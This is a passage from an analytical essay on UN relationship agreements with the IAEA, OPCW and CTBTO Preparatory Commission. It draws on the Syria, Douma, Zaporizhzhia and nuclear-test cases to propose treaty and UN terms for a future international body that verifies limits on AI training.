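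### The joint mission in Syria

The UN's help matters most when inspectors go to war zones. The agreements provide for this help through general promises of cooperation and supplementary arrangements between the executive heads. Article XII of the OPCW's agreement also leaves the cost to separate arrangements. The largest joint operation by the UN and the OPCW was the removal of Syria's chemical weapons in 2013 and 2014.

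The OPCW had inspectors who could identify and verify chemical weapons, but it had never worked in a civil war. In resolution 2118 the Security Council authorized the UN to send an advance team to help. The first 19 OPCW inspectors and 14 UN staff reached Damascus on 1 October 2013, four days after the Council's vote. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon then proposed a joint mission of about 100 people with a support base in Cyprus, and the two organizations established it on 16 October.

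The OPCW and the UN divided the work by expertise. OPCW staff inspected the sites and verified the destruction of weapons and equipment. The UN handled security, transport, communications and contacts with the government and the opposition. Sigrid Kaag, a Dutch UN official, led the mission as Special Coordinator and answered to both Ban and the OPCW's Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü. Each organization raised voluntary contributions through its own trust fund.

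By the end of October, inspectors had visited 21 of the 23 sites Syria had declared. The other two were too dangerous to reach. For one of them, near Aleppo, inspectors later relied on sealed cameras that Syrian personnel carried to the site. This was a reasonable compromise, but it made the inspectors depend on the government they were inspecting.

Removing the chemicals took much longer. Syria missed the deadline of 31 December 2013 for the most dangerous ones, and the first shipment left the port of Latakia a week later. The last left on 23 June 2014, bringing the total removed to about 1,300 tonnes. Neither the UN nor the OPCW could have supplied all the ships the operation needed. Danish and Norwegian ships carried the cargo, Russian and Chinese warships helped escort it, and an American ship neutralized the worst chemicals at sea.

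The mission closed on 30 September 2014. It had removed Syria's declared stockpile but could not remove what Syria had hidden, and the chemical attacks continued, as Koblentz points out.

The OPCW gained the ability to operate in a war, which it could not have developed in a few weeks. In return, it accepted a leader from the UN and relied on UN officers to decide which roads were safe. It kept control of the technical findings, and the arrangement had a limited task and an end date. These terms look good for the OPCW, but they were possible only because Russia and the United States both wanted the mission to succeed.

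### Waiting to enter Douma

The OPCW's dependence on UN security had worse consequences in April 2018. An attack on 7 April killed dozens of people in Douma, a town near Damascus that was about to pass from rebel to government control. OPCW inspectors reached Damascus on 14 April, hours after the United States, Britain and France had bombed Syrian targets in response. The inspectors then waited a week to enter Douma.

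The governments involved disagreed about the reason. On 16 April Üzümcü told the Executive Council that Syrian and Russian officials had raised unresolved security issues. Syria offered instead to bring 22 witnesses to Damascus. Russia said the inspectors lacked approval from the UN's Department of Safety and Security, which assesses risks to UN staff and others under its protection. A UN spokesperson replied that the UN had given the necessary clearances.

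The next day a UN security team went to look at the sites without the inspectors. A large crowd gathered at the first site, and the team withdrew. At the second, the team came under small-arms fire and someone set off an explosive. The decision to send the inspectors was Üzümcü's, and he announced on 18 April that he would do so only once the UN department approved and they could have unhindered access.

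The inspectors first entered Douma on 21 April, two weeks after the attack. By then the dead had been buried, and the inspectors never examined the bodies. Western officials worried that someone had tampered with the evidence while Russian and Syrian forces controlled the town. The inspectors still collected samples and studied two gas cylinders, and in March 2019 the OPCW published its conclusion about chlorine.

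The delay therefore weakened the evidence and made the finding easier to attack, though it did not prevent one. The UN does not deserve most of the blame. The gunfire on 17 April was real, and in May 2014 attackers had hit a convoy of OPCW inspectors and UN staff elsewhere in Syria. Even with its own guards, the OPCW would have needed Syrian and Russian cooperation. But because the OPCW relied on UN clearance, Russia could shift the blame to the UN, and outsiders had trouble working out who was holding up the inspection.

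### Crossing the front line to Zaporizhzhia

Russia made a similar accusation in 2022, claiming that the UN Secretariat had blocked the IAEA's planned June visit to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. On 15 August the UN's spokesperson, Stéphane Dujarric, answered that the Secretariat had no authority to block or cancel IAEA activities. He added that the UN had enough vehicles and security staff in Ukraine to support a mission from Kyiv if Russia and Ukraine agreed.

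President Putin first demanded a route through Russia. Ukraine objected, and using that route could have looked like accepting Russia's control of the plant. The UN already had people and armoured vehicles on the Ukrainian side, so its support made the route from Kyiv practical.

Grossi and his team left Vienna on 29 August and crossed the front line on 1 September in a convoy with UN vehicles and security officers. Fighting that morning delayed them for about three hours, and Grossi decided to continue knowing that the risk had increased. He left the plant that afternoon. From 5 September the Agency kept two experts permanently at the plant, where they could check the conflicting Russian and Ukrainian accounts.

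Maintaining a permanent presence also meant that staff had to cross the front repeatedly. In December 2024 a drone badly damaged an IAEA vehicle during a staff rotation, though nobody was hurt. In early 2025 fighting forced the Agency to postpone another rotation, and the replacements eventually travelled through Russian-held territory, despite Ukraine's objections.

The same UN department supported the inspectors at Douma and at Zaporizhzhia, and neither relationship agreement gave it a veto over them. Üzümcü chose to wait for the department's approval, while Grossi was ready to go on after hearing the risks. The conditions were different, and Grossi might also have waited if his advance party had come under fire at the plant. But the two cases suggest an organization can use the UN's vehicles and advice and still make the final decision itself, if its head is willing to take responsibility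 for people getting hurt.

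## An agreement for a body whose treaty is not yet in force

The IAEA and the OPCW made their agreements with the UN after their founding treaties had taken effect. The CTBTO Preparatory Commission has had such an agreement since June 2000, although the test-ban treaty is still not in force. An AI treaty could easily be delayed in the same way, so it matters how the Commission obtained its agreement and how much the agreement has helped.

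### How the signatories created the Commission

The General Assembly adopted the test-ban treaty on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. On 19 November the states that had signed it met in New York and created the Preparatory Commission by a resolution, which no parliament had to ratify. CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996) gives the Commission "standing as an international organization" and the authority to enter into agreements. Without such a clause, the UN would have had difficulty finding a body to sign with, because the treaty's own organization did not yet exist.

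Johnson (1996) reported in *First Preparatory Commission Meeting of the CTBTO* that the Commission's first session broke off on 22 November without agreement on a budget, a structure or personnel. Under the resolution, members try to decide by consensus, and if they can't, the chair must spend another 24 hours seeking consensus before they vote. They finally set up the staff in Vienna in March 1997, with Wolfgang Hoffmann in charge.

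The resolution did not instruct the Commission to make an agreement with the UN, so the Commission relied on its general authority to make one. According to the United Nations text, the General Assembly noted that the Commission "has the status of an international organization" when it asked the Secretary-General in December 1999 to negotiate the agreement. This settled any doubt at the UN about dealing with an interim body.

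According to the CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission and the United Nations conclude an agreement*, its Preparatory Commission was the first such body to have a relationship agreement with the UN. The IAEA's preparatory commission negotiated a text in 1957 but left its approval to the Agency. The OPCW's preparatory commission worked from 1993 to 1997 without an agreement. Both commissions were short-lived, but by the time Hoffmann signed the CTBTO agreement in May 2000, the US Senate had rejected the test-ban treaty, and his organization could expect a long wait for it to enter into force.

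### What the Commission can do in the meantime

Most of the Commission's powers come from the 1996 resolution, which allows it to run the monitoring system and data centre provisionally, "pending their formal commissioning". By October 2025 it had certified 307 of the 337 planned facilities, according to CTBTO (2025). Under the UN agreement, the UN also recognises the Commission's legal status, exchanges information with it and allows it to use UN travel documents.

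The Commission, which has facilities in some 89 countries, described the travel documents as particularly important to its work. They are more useful to the OPCW, because its inspectors' UN documents reprint the protections in the Chemical Weapons Convention, including immunity from arrest. The Commission's treaty is not in force, so there are no treaty protections to reprint in its staff's documents.

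Under Article II(2) of the agreement, as published by the United Nations, the UN and the Commission also cooperate in trying to bring the treaty into force. If a majority of the ratifying states ask, the Secretary-General convenes a conference on speeding up ratification. States have held one about every two years since 1999. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 specific states ratify it. Ten of them have done so since the first conference, most recently Indonesia in February 2012, though Russia later withdrew its ratification. The conferences decide by consensus and cannot waive a missing ratification.

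The agreement cannot give the Commission the treaty's enforcement powers. Only the treaty's future Executive Council could order an on-site inspection, and at least 30 of its 51 members would have to vote in favor. For now the Commission may write an inspection manual, train inspectors and test their equipment. Robert Floyd, the Commission's head, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, rehearsed an inspection in Namibia in November 2026. Some played the inspectors and others the inspected state, and the organizers planted fake evidence of an explosion.

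The Commission also cannot refer a violation to the UN. The permanent organization could, so it would need different terms. The agreement has no clause for the transition from one body to the other. Under the 1996 resolution, the Commission's rights and obligations would pass to the new organization, but that resolution does not bind the UN. The two sides would probably have to amend or replace the agreement.

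### North Korea's tests

The monitoring network was only partly built when North Korea first tested a nuclear device in October 2006, but its stations recorded the explosion, which had a yield of less than a kiloton. About two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife in Canada detected traces of radioactive xenon, a gas that nuclear explosions produce. The xenon was valuable evidence because seismic waves can show that there was an explosion but not that it was nuclear. Stations in Japan and Russia found xenon again almost eight weeks after the third test, which was in February 2013. The network found no conclusive radioactive traces of the other four tests.

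| Test | Seismic magnitude, as measured by the Commission | Security Council's sanctions resolution | Days from test to resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 1718 | 5 |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 1874 | 18 |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 2094 | 23 |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | 2270 | 56 |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | 2321 | 82 |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 2375 | 8 |

The Commission sent its findings to the signatory states, and Council members called for meetings after North Korea's own announcements. The Council's 2006 resolution expressed concern at North Korea's "claim" to have tested a weapon, so its stated basis for acting was the announcement rather than the monitoring data.

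Most Council members could also check the facts themselves. Except for Pakistan in 2013, every state on the Council at the time of a test had signed the treaty and was entitled to the Commission's data. The long delays in 2016 came from bargaining over sanctions, mainly between the United States and China, not from doubt about what North Korea had done.

The Council has supported the Commission politically. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) reports that resolution 2310 of 2016 urged states that had not ratified the treaty to do so, and urged all states to give the Commission full financial and technical support. Forty-two states co-sponsored the resolution, including Israel, which has not ratified the treaty. But the resolution gave the Commission no power to inspect.

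### The accusation against China

The Commission has found it harder to deal with a test that the accused state denies. The difficulty began on 30 October 2025, when President Trump ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, without making clear whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile tests. Floyd replied the same day that the monitoring system "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet". His later statements made clear that this claim was too strong.

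On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had secretly tested a nuclear device on 22 June 2020. He also accused it of preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons, according to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026). DiNanno said China had hidden the explosion by "decoupling", which means setting off a device in a large underground chamber to muffle the seismic waves.

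Floyd answered within hours. He said in a statement that the system had detected nothing that day with the characteristics of a nuclear test, and that later analysis had not changed this (CTBTO, 2026). He added that the system could reliably detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. Five days later, China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited the statement in his country's defence, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

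On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, gave details of a magnitude 2.75 event near China's Lop Nur test site. Floyd then said in a second statement that the network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at the time in question. They were far below the 500-tonne level, and he said the data could not show what had caused them (CTBTO).

The two statements do not quite contradict each other, but the second was much less helpful to China. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, found it unclear why Floyd had not mentioned the events the first time and suggested that American officials might have been in contact with his staff. A simpler explanation is that Floyd first addressed whether the network had detected a nuclear test, and journalists then asked about a particular signal. Either way, he should have published both facts on the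 first day.

Outside experts could not settle the matter either. Osugi reports that the Norwegian seismic institute NORSAR put the events at between 3 and 15 tonnes and could not rule out small earthquakes. China could still have carried out a test, since a muffled explosion would also look small, but these findings give the American accusation little support, and nobody has announced finding radioactive traces.

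If the treaty had been in force, the United States could have asked China for an explanation through the new organization or requested an inspection. Inspectors arriving in the summer of 2020 might have found short-lived radioactive gases that would be long gone by 2026. *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira 2026) points out that the Commission cannot investigate further without these procedures. The United States and China are among the nine states that must still ratify the treaty before the procedures can be used.

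Ratification looks no closer. In 2025 the United States cast the only vote against the test-ban resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee, explaining that it was "not currently pursuing" ratification. This wording may matter legally because it stops just short of saying that the United States will not join. A state that has signed a treaty must not defeat the treaty's purpose while it considers ratifying, but that duty ends if the state makes clear that it will not join.

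Floyd has mostly had to rely on persuasion. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Head of nuclear test ban body issues warning to US and Russia* (2026), he visited Moscow and told Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov that an unconstrained return to testing was in no state's interest, and he also met State Department officials. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said that by September 2026 the Trump administration had taken no active steps that year towards an explosive test, but he believed it was still considering one.

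Kimball wants the nuclear powers to reassure each other without waiting for the treaty to enter into force. He points to a 2023 proposal by Jill Hruby, then head of the US nuclear weapons agency, that the United States, Russia and China bring radiation detectors to one another's subcritical experiments, which do not produce a self-sustaining chain reaction. This could work, but each government would have to agree, and the Commission cannot make them.

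### Provisional application

The OPCW faced a much smaller problem, because only its UN agreement was still awaiting approval. Under Article XVI(2) of the text that the UN General Assembly approved, both sides were to treat the agreement as binding from the day they signed it in October 2000.

If an urgent case had come up in the months before final approval, the two organizations would already have had rules for passing it to the Security Council. Either the Conference or the Assembly could still have rejected terms already in use, but the risk was small because the OPCW's Executive Council had approved the wording before signature. The Preparatory Commission's agreement has no such clause and hardly needed one, since it entered into force 20 days after signature.

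Provisionally applying an agreement with the UN still requires an organization to apply it. States could go further and apply the founding treaty itself before it enters into force. In 1992 the members of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe did this for nearly four months, including its inspections, while the last ratifications came in. Syria provisionally applied the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, so OPCW inspectors were in Damascus almost two weeks before the Convention formally bound Syria.

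Both cases depended on the consent of the states that the inspectors would visit. The test-ban signatories could agree to accept inspections provisionally, but a government unwilling to ratify the treaty would probably refuse this too. If China refused, the other signatories would be opening their own territory to inspectors while China's test site at Lop Nur stayed closed.

### Whether a stopgap becomes permanent

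The best argument for an interim body is that it can build a working system before states agree to bring the treaty into force. If the signatories had waited for all 44 ratifications, they would have had no common monitoring system when North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and governments without good seismic networks would have had to rely on what the United States, Russia or China told them about the test. The staff, stations and inspection manuals are also ready to pass to the permanent organization if the treaty enters into force.

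An interim body can also keep reluctant states involved. Russia kept its seat on the Commission after revoking its ratification, and could still send experts to Namibia.

The same arrangement gives states a reason not to ratify. They already receive the data and vote on the budget, and they do not have to admit inspectors. The 1996 resolution sets no end date for the Commission, which continues until the close of the treaty's first Conference. The Commission's preparatory phase has lasted thirty years, compared with four for the OPCW's.

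Little evidence suggests that the Commission itself caused this delay. The Arms Control Association (2025) blames the treaty's "onerous" ratification rule, which lets any one of the 44 states hold up the rest. When the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, many senators doubted that anyone could verify it, so a working monitoring system should have made ratification easier. Russia said it revoked its ratification because the United States had never ratified, and the Commission's convenience to its members played little part in that decision.

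Running a temporary organization for decades has drawbacks. In August 2026 the EU stressed that the Commission's data must remain available despite its frozen budget, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026). Governments may also come to treat the monitoring system as sufficient, although the treaty's negotiators added inspections for disputes like the one over Lop Nur.

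An interim AI body would probably achieve less than the Commission has, because secret training is harder to detect from abroad than a nuclear explosion. Satellites can find a large data centre and roughly indicate its power use, but cannot show which model a company is training there. Signatories could declare their chips to an interim body and let it test monitoring equipment at sites they chose. It would still have no way to enter a data centre whose government had signed the treaty and then declined to ratify it.

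## Which terms an AI body should seek and which would make it dependent

An AI body could take most of the wording of its UN agreement from those of the IAEA, OPCW and CTBTO. But the terms would be harder to apply, because the states it would most need to inspect hold Security Council vetoes, companies own much of the evidence, and a violation could be over within days.

### What is different about AI

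*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes the United States and China as the centres of most frontier AI development, so an AI body would have to report on companies based in permanent members of the UN Security Council. The IAEA has rarely had to accuse states with vetoes, since its safeguards are mainly for countries without nuclear weapons. Even so, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) counts the permanent members' ability to shield their allies and partners among the weaknesses of the IAEA as a model for AI.

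Nuclear inspectors mostly measure material, whereas AI inspectors would have to find out what computers had been used for. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), AI inspectors would need to identify the models, data and code a developer had used, so that they could test them against the rules. They would also have to account for the use of known data centres and look for hidden ones.

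Inspectors would have access to many secrets under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues. A developer planning a medium-sized training run would first have to show them all its code and training data, and the international body could also ask for copies of the model during training. These copies contain the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone who steals the weights has the model. States would also register the location, serial numbers and connections of every large cluster of AI chips, and that list could help a hostile air force choose targets. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, acknowledge that wider access for inspectors would make cheating harder but raise privacy and security concerns.

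How fast a violation could happen depends on the limit. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100 chip, a common unit of AI computing power, performs up to 989 trillion operations a second, so 10,000 of them would reach that limit in 28 hours. At half speed, which is more realistic, they would need a little over two days. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four proposals with training limits from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. At the highest limit, even 100,000 chips at half speed would need almost eight months, enough time for several board meetings.

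*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that critics of an "IAEA for AI" often raise the speed of AI development and the role of private actors. Both are good reasons for an AI body to have terms that differ from the IAEA's, but neither shows that it should have no agreement with the UN.

### What the treaty must supply and what the UN can add

A relationship agreement cannot give a body powers that its founding treaty does not grant. The OPCW's duty to refer grave cases, for example, comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also requires the Executive Council to inform all member states at the same time, according to the text on acts.co.za. If an AI treaty left out referral, an agreement with the UN could not add it.

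| Term | Founding treaty | Agreement with the UN |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | Who makes a finding, by what vote and how soon | Delivery to the Security Council and General Assembly |
| Emergency notice | The executive head's power to give it, and protection from dismissal | Fast circulation |
| Disclosure | What the body may never release | The UN's duty to protect what it receives |
| Hearings | Whether the head needs the board's permission | Attendance and written statements |
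| UN policy | No duty to conform | "Due regard" |
| Money | Dues, reserves and penalties for late payment | No UN review of the budget |
| Advisory opinions | Who in the body may ask for one | The UN's authorization |
| Field support | Right of entry and visas | Travel documents, vehicles and security advice |
| Interim start | A preparatory commission and its powers | Recognition of the commission and transfer to its successor |

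Relationship agreements are slow to change. Amendments to the IAEA's must be approved by both its General Conference and the UN General Assembly. But Article XXII, in the text published by the IAEA, lets the Secretary-General and the Director General make working arrangements on their own. An AI body could use similar arrangements to set delivery deadlines and encryption rules. Its agreement should also include a review clause, which none of the three agreements has, because nobody knows what AI inspections will look like in five years.

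### Referral and the vote

The IAEA's rules are the best starting point for referral. Its Board can find a violation by a majority of those voting and must then report it, but the lack of a deadline let the Board wait fifteen months over Iran. An AI treaty could fix this:

> The board shall vote within seven days of an inspection report on whether a state has exceeded a training limit or refused an inspection. A majority of those voting shall decide, and the accused state shall not vote. The board shall send any finding of a violation to the Security Council and the General Assembly within two days.

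The OPCW's test of "particular gravity" seems unnecessary here, because negotiators can set a numerical training limit where they think the danger begins. The board could deal with smaller breaches, such as a chip register filed late, by itself. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) similarly reserves referral for serious or repeated violations.

The deadlines would leave less time for diplomacy, and some board members might vote against a finding just to keep talks alive.

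A more serious objection is that the United States and China would refuse to join a body that could outvote them. Scher and colleagues seem to expect this, since the Executive Council in their treaty would start with only those two members and act by consensus, so the Council could never find either of them in violation. Requiring a two-thirds majority of those voting would be a better concession than a veto. All eight contested votes that the IAEA's Board held on North Korea, Iran and Syria between 1993 and 2026 would have met the two-thirds requirement.

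### The channel and the executive head's notice

The IAEA reports to the Security Council directly, while the OPCW goes through the Secretary-General. An AI body should prefer the IAEA's route:

> The body shall deliver its findings and notices to the President of the Security Council, with a copy to the Secretary-General.

This might save a day, but it would leave the Secretary-General less involved and perhaps less willing to support the body in public. The best objection is that there is little to fix, because the OPCW's reports on Syria went through the Secretary-General for more than a decade without any sign that he held them back. An AI body could give up this term if the UN promised to forward everything within 24 hours.

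Emergency notice matters more, and none of the three agreements quite provides for it. The IAEA's comes closest. Its duty to notify the Council falls on "the Agency", without specifying who acts for it, and in 2025 the Board treated the timing as its own decision. An AI treaty should name the executive head:

> If the executive head has credible evidence that a prohibited training run is under way or about to begin, he or she may notify the Security Council at once, giving the facts without judging whether the state has broken the treaty.

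The draft by Scher and colleagues already gives the Director-General comparable powers. He or she could change the limits on training for thirty days without the Executive Council's approval, and release detailed information to the public to reduce the risk of human extinction.

The risk is a false alarm. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that data centres with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody hides them, but that hidden ones with up to 100,000 cannot be ruled out. The head would therefore sometimes have to rely on a whistleblower or on one government's intelligence about another. A mistake could be dangerous, because the same draft treaty lets states respond to "credible evidence" with sabotage or military strikes as a last resort.

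Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could respond to ambiguous evidence by asking for clarification, then investigating the suspicious site more closely, then using more intrusive methods. In extreme cases, inspectors could demand that the developer switch off its chips during the investigation. An executive head could take at least the first of these steps before alerting the Council.

The strongest objection is that governments would dismiss a head who used this power against them, as the OPCW's members dismissed José Bustani for less. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the Executive Council recall the Director-General and lists no grounds for doing so. An AI treaty should allow dismissal only for serious misconduct, and only after an independent panel has heard the case.

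### Limits on disclosure

An AI body should combine the OPCW's limits on what it must disclose with the UN's duty of confidentiality in the Preparatory Commission's agreement, published in the UN General Assembly's *Agreement to Regulate the Relationship between the United Nations* (2000):

> The body shall give the Security Council its conclusions and a summary of the evidence, but no model weights, source code, training data or site plans. The United Nations shall keep confidential whatever the body marks as confidential.

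Copying the IAEA's broader duty to inform the Security Council would make an AI body dependent on the Council. It would also be unfair in practice, because the United States could probably veto a request for an American company's files, while Canada, which has no veto, could not block one for a Canadian company's.

A body can also protect secrets by not collecting them. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers keep sensitive data encrypted in their own country, perhaps for only a few days, and that the verifier choose random samples to retain for later checks. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, proposes that an AI system review a company's code and tell human inspectors only whether it complies. He warns that inspectors would have to make sure the review took place every time and that nobody had tricked the system. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without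 Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes a device that would record traffic between a data centre and the outside world for later checking, and whoever held those records would need to guard them.

If the body kept its evidence secret, the Council would have to take its conclusions partly on trust. An accused government would reply that the inspectors were hiding the evidence because it was weak, and outsiders could not easily prove otherwise. The body could let a few experts from neutral countries examine the evidence in a secure room. Scher and colleagues instead propose that the body pass everything, unfiltered, to the United States and China. That might satisfy those two, but every other member would know only what the body or one of the two governments chose to share.

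### Hearings and UN policy

For hearings, the IAEA's terms are again the better model:

> The executive head may accept any invitation from the Security Council without the board's permission, and the United Nations shall circulate the body's written statements to all Council members within 24 hours.

A right to address the Security Council uninvited would be more valuable, but a relationship agreement probably can't provide it, because the General Assembly approves these agreements and Article 30 of the UN Charter leaves the Council to make its own rules of procedure. The draft clause may draw the head into the Council's disputes, as happened to Fernando Arias over Syria. The Council can already invite anyone it likes, but under the clause the head could speak even if the board failed to agree on a mandate.

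On UN policy, the OPCW's promise of "due regard", in the text approved by the UN General Assembly, is enough:

> The body shall take UN policy on AI into account but shall decide for itself whether to follow it.

If an AI body had a duty like the IAEA's to act "in conformity with" UN disarmament policy, a government accused of a violation could argue that the finding was invalid because the inspectors had ignored a General Assembly resolution. The IAEA has had this duty for almost seventy years without visible harm, however, so an AI body might reasonably use its bargaining power on other terms. The looser wording would reduce small states' influence somewhat, because the Assembly is where they have the most votes. Reserving seats for them on the AI body's board would partly make up for this.

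### Money

None of the three bodies has solved the problem of late payment. The Preparatory Commission has the strictest rule, so it is the best starting point, but an AI body would need something tougher:

> Each state shall deposit a year's dues when it joins, and a state that falls six months behind shall lose its vote until it pays.

The deposits would cover a year in which no member paid. The main drawback is that joining would be expensive, especially for the largest economies. A government trying to stop an inspection would gladly give up its vote, so the deposit matters more than that penalty.

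Scher and colleagues propose that only members of the Executive Council fund the regular budget. The first members would be the United States and China, so either could cripple inspections by withholding its share. This would make the body far more dependent than any term in the UN agreements would. The IAEA must send its budget to the General Assembly for comment, which creates much less dependence. An AI body should still leave this duty out, since it would give the Assembly a yearly occasion to argue about AI inspections.

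### Legal advice and help in the field

The IAEA's standing permission to consult the International Court of Justice is better than the OPCW's need to ask the General Assembly each time. An AI treaty could also give a minority access to the Court:

> The board may ask the Court for an advisory opinion on the meaning of the AI treaty, and shall do so if a third of its members request it. A request shall not delay a finding.

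Such a treaty would need interpreting. The draft by Scher and colleagues limits further training of a model that existed before the treaty to 10^23 operations, a tenth of the limit for a new model. If a company built a model partly out of one that existed before the treaty, a run of 5 × 10^23 operations might be legal or illegal depending on whether it counted as training a new model or as further training of the old one.

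The Court might interpret the limits more narrowly than the inspectors would like. Advisory opinions also usually take many months, and none of the three bodies has ever requested one. The clause would help with recurring disputes over definitions, but it could not stop a training run.

For help in the field, the IAEA's practice at Zaporizhzhia is a better guide than the wording of any of the agreements:

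> The United Nations shall provide travel documents, transport and security advice on request, and the executive head shall decide whether inspectors go.

The body's head would then be responsible if inspectors were hurt. The UN might refuse to lend vehicles for a journey it considered unsafe, so the body would need money to hire its own. But under these terms, a government could not blame a delay on missing UN clearance, as Russia did over Douma.

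Most data centres are in peaceful places, where visa problems are more likely than fighting to delay inspectors. Scher and colleagues would give a state 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site, but a visa application alone could take that long. The treaty should copy the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires states to issue inspectors visas in advance that are valid for at least two years. It could also station auditors permanently inside the leading companies, as Scher suggests. His precedent is the American regulator that has kept resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978. He notes that no state has ever used its right under the Convention to demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another, so an AI body shouldn't rely on such inspections alone.

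### An interim start

The test-ban Preparatory Commission is the obvious model for a body whose treaty is not yet in force, but it needs an end date:

> From the day of signature, a preparatory commission may receive chip registers, test monitoring equipment and deal with the United Nations under this agreement. These powers end after five years unless a majority of signatories renews them.

The commission would have plenty to do. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the more effective methods of checking how chips are used need at least two years of development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as possible now, but labour-intensive and unable to monitor continuously.

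States would be paying for a body that could not yet require any data centre to admit it, and they might be content to leave it that way. A five-year limit would at least make governments vote on whether to continue, though it could also end a useful system if they lost interest. The UN agreement should state that it will transfer to the permanent body, a provision the Commission's agreement lacks.

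### An invented case

Suppose the treaty is in force with a limit of 10^24 operations. A company in a permanent member of the Security Council has a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents, and has declared that the centre serves customers. Inspectors notice that the traffic between the chips is much heavier than this work needs and looks like training. The heavy traffic began three days earlier. At half speed, the chips would have performed about 1.3 × 10^24 operations by then. The company replies that it is training a medical model, a use the treaty lets the AI body exempt, but it never applied for an exemption.

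Under the draft terms, the executive head asks the government for an explanation and asks the company to pause. Only they and the inspectors see the readings, and the case can end at this stage if the government and the company cooperate. The government refuses, citing national security.

On Wednesday the head notifies the Security Council. The notice includes the country, the number of chips, the estimated amount of computing and the refusal, but not the company's code or methods. All fifteen members have it by Thursday, and one asks for a meeting. The accused government cannot veto the agenda, but if it objects, the meeting needs nine votes, and the Council's discussion can end with that vote.

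The board votes the following Monday. The accused state does not vote, and the other 34 members split 14 in favour and 9 against, with 11 abstentions, which is enough for a finding. If six supporters had abstained instead, the case would have ended at the board. By Wednesday the Council and the General Assembly have the finding and a summary of the evidence. The accused government vetoes sanctions and the Assembly holds a debate, after which the UN can do little more.

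The table applies the rules of the existing bodies to the same case and assumes similar support among their members.

| | Draft terms | IAEA | OPCW | Preparatory Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can warn the Council early | Executive head | Director General, in writing, unless the Board forbids it | Director-General, if the Executive Council agrees | Any signatory state, for itself |
| Who decides there was a violation | Majority of those voting, without the accused | Majority of those voting, including the accused | Two-thirds of all members, including the accused | Nobody; each state judges for itself |
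| Result | Finding, 14 to 9 | Finding, 14 to 10 | No finding | No vote |
| What is disclosed | A summary to the Council and the Assembly | A report to members, the Council and the Assembly | Little outside the OPCW | All monitoring data to every signatory |
| Where the case can stop | Board vote, then veto | Board vote, the Board's choice of date, then veto | Executive Council vote | At the door, since it has no right to inspect |

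Under the IAEA's rules, the Board would reach the same finding but could then do nothing with it for a year. Under the OPCW's rules, the case would not reach the Council unless another government made the accusation itself. The Preparatory Commission could not have sent inspectors. If it had sensors in the data centre, its practice of sharing data with all signatories would give rival governments a detailed record of the company's work.

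Even the draft terms would be too slow to prevent the violation. The run was over the limit before anyone noticed, and the company may well have finished the model before the board voted. Only a power to stop the chips could have limited the damage. Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, the international body could order a pause in training, and the chips might have a remote off switch. Baker and colleagues urge caution with such tools and suggest requiring several parties to approve their use. In this case, the power to stop the chips would have mattered more than any term the UN could agree to, and only the founding treaty can grant it.

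### How the other two views would answer

By staying outside the UN, the AI body could issue an official finding that no permanent member could block, even if a veto then stopped its case in the Security Council. Other governments could use the finding to justify cutting off chip sales. The Council could still impose sanctions if the accused state had no veto and no permanent member protected it.

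They might also accept the draft terms as a starting point. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research and small power reactors and were greatly expanded later. Under Robinson's 2025 proposal, as described in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, the UN would convene an AI agency, and the United States and China would negotiate its first version by 2028. Terms like these could determine how independent of the UN such an agency would be.

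The arguments against any tie to the UN are convincing as long as Washington and Beijing are cooperating. Opponents would say that the UN contributed a letter, two debates and a veto, that every extra recipient of a report is another possible leak, and that the two governments will settle such a case between themselves whatever 34 others think. But if one of the two is the accused, the rules of Scher and colleagues let it block both the inspection and the finding, while the other receives all the body's data and may act on "credible evidence". The other government could impose sanctions or appeal to the Security Council, which the draft lists among the steps that should normally come before force. If those failed, it could turn to a cyberattack or an air strike. A vote by countries that belong to neither side would at least give it better grounds for acting than its own suspicions, and might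 show that those suspicions were wrong.
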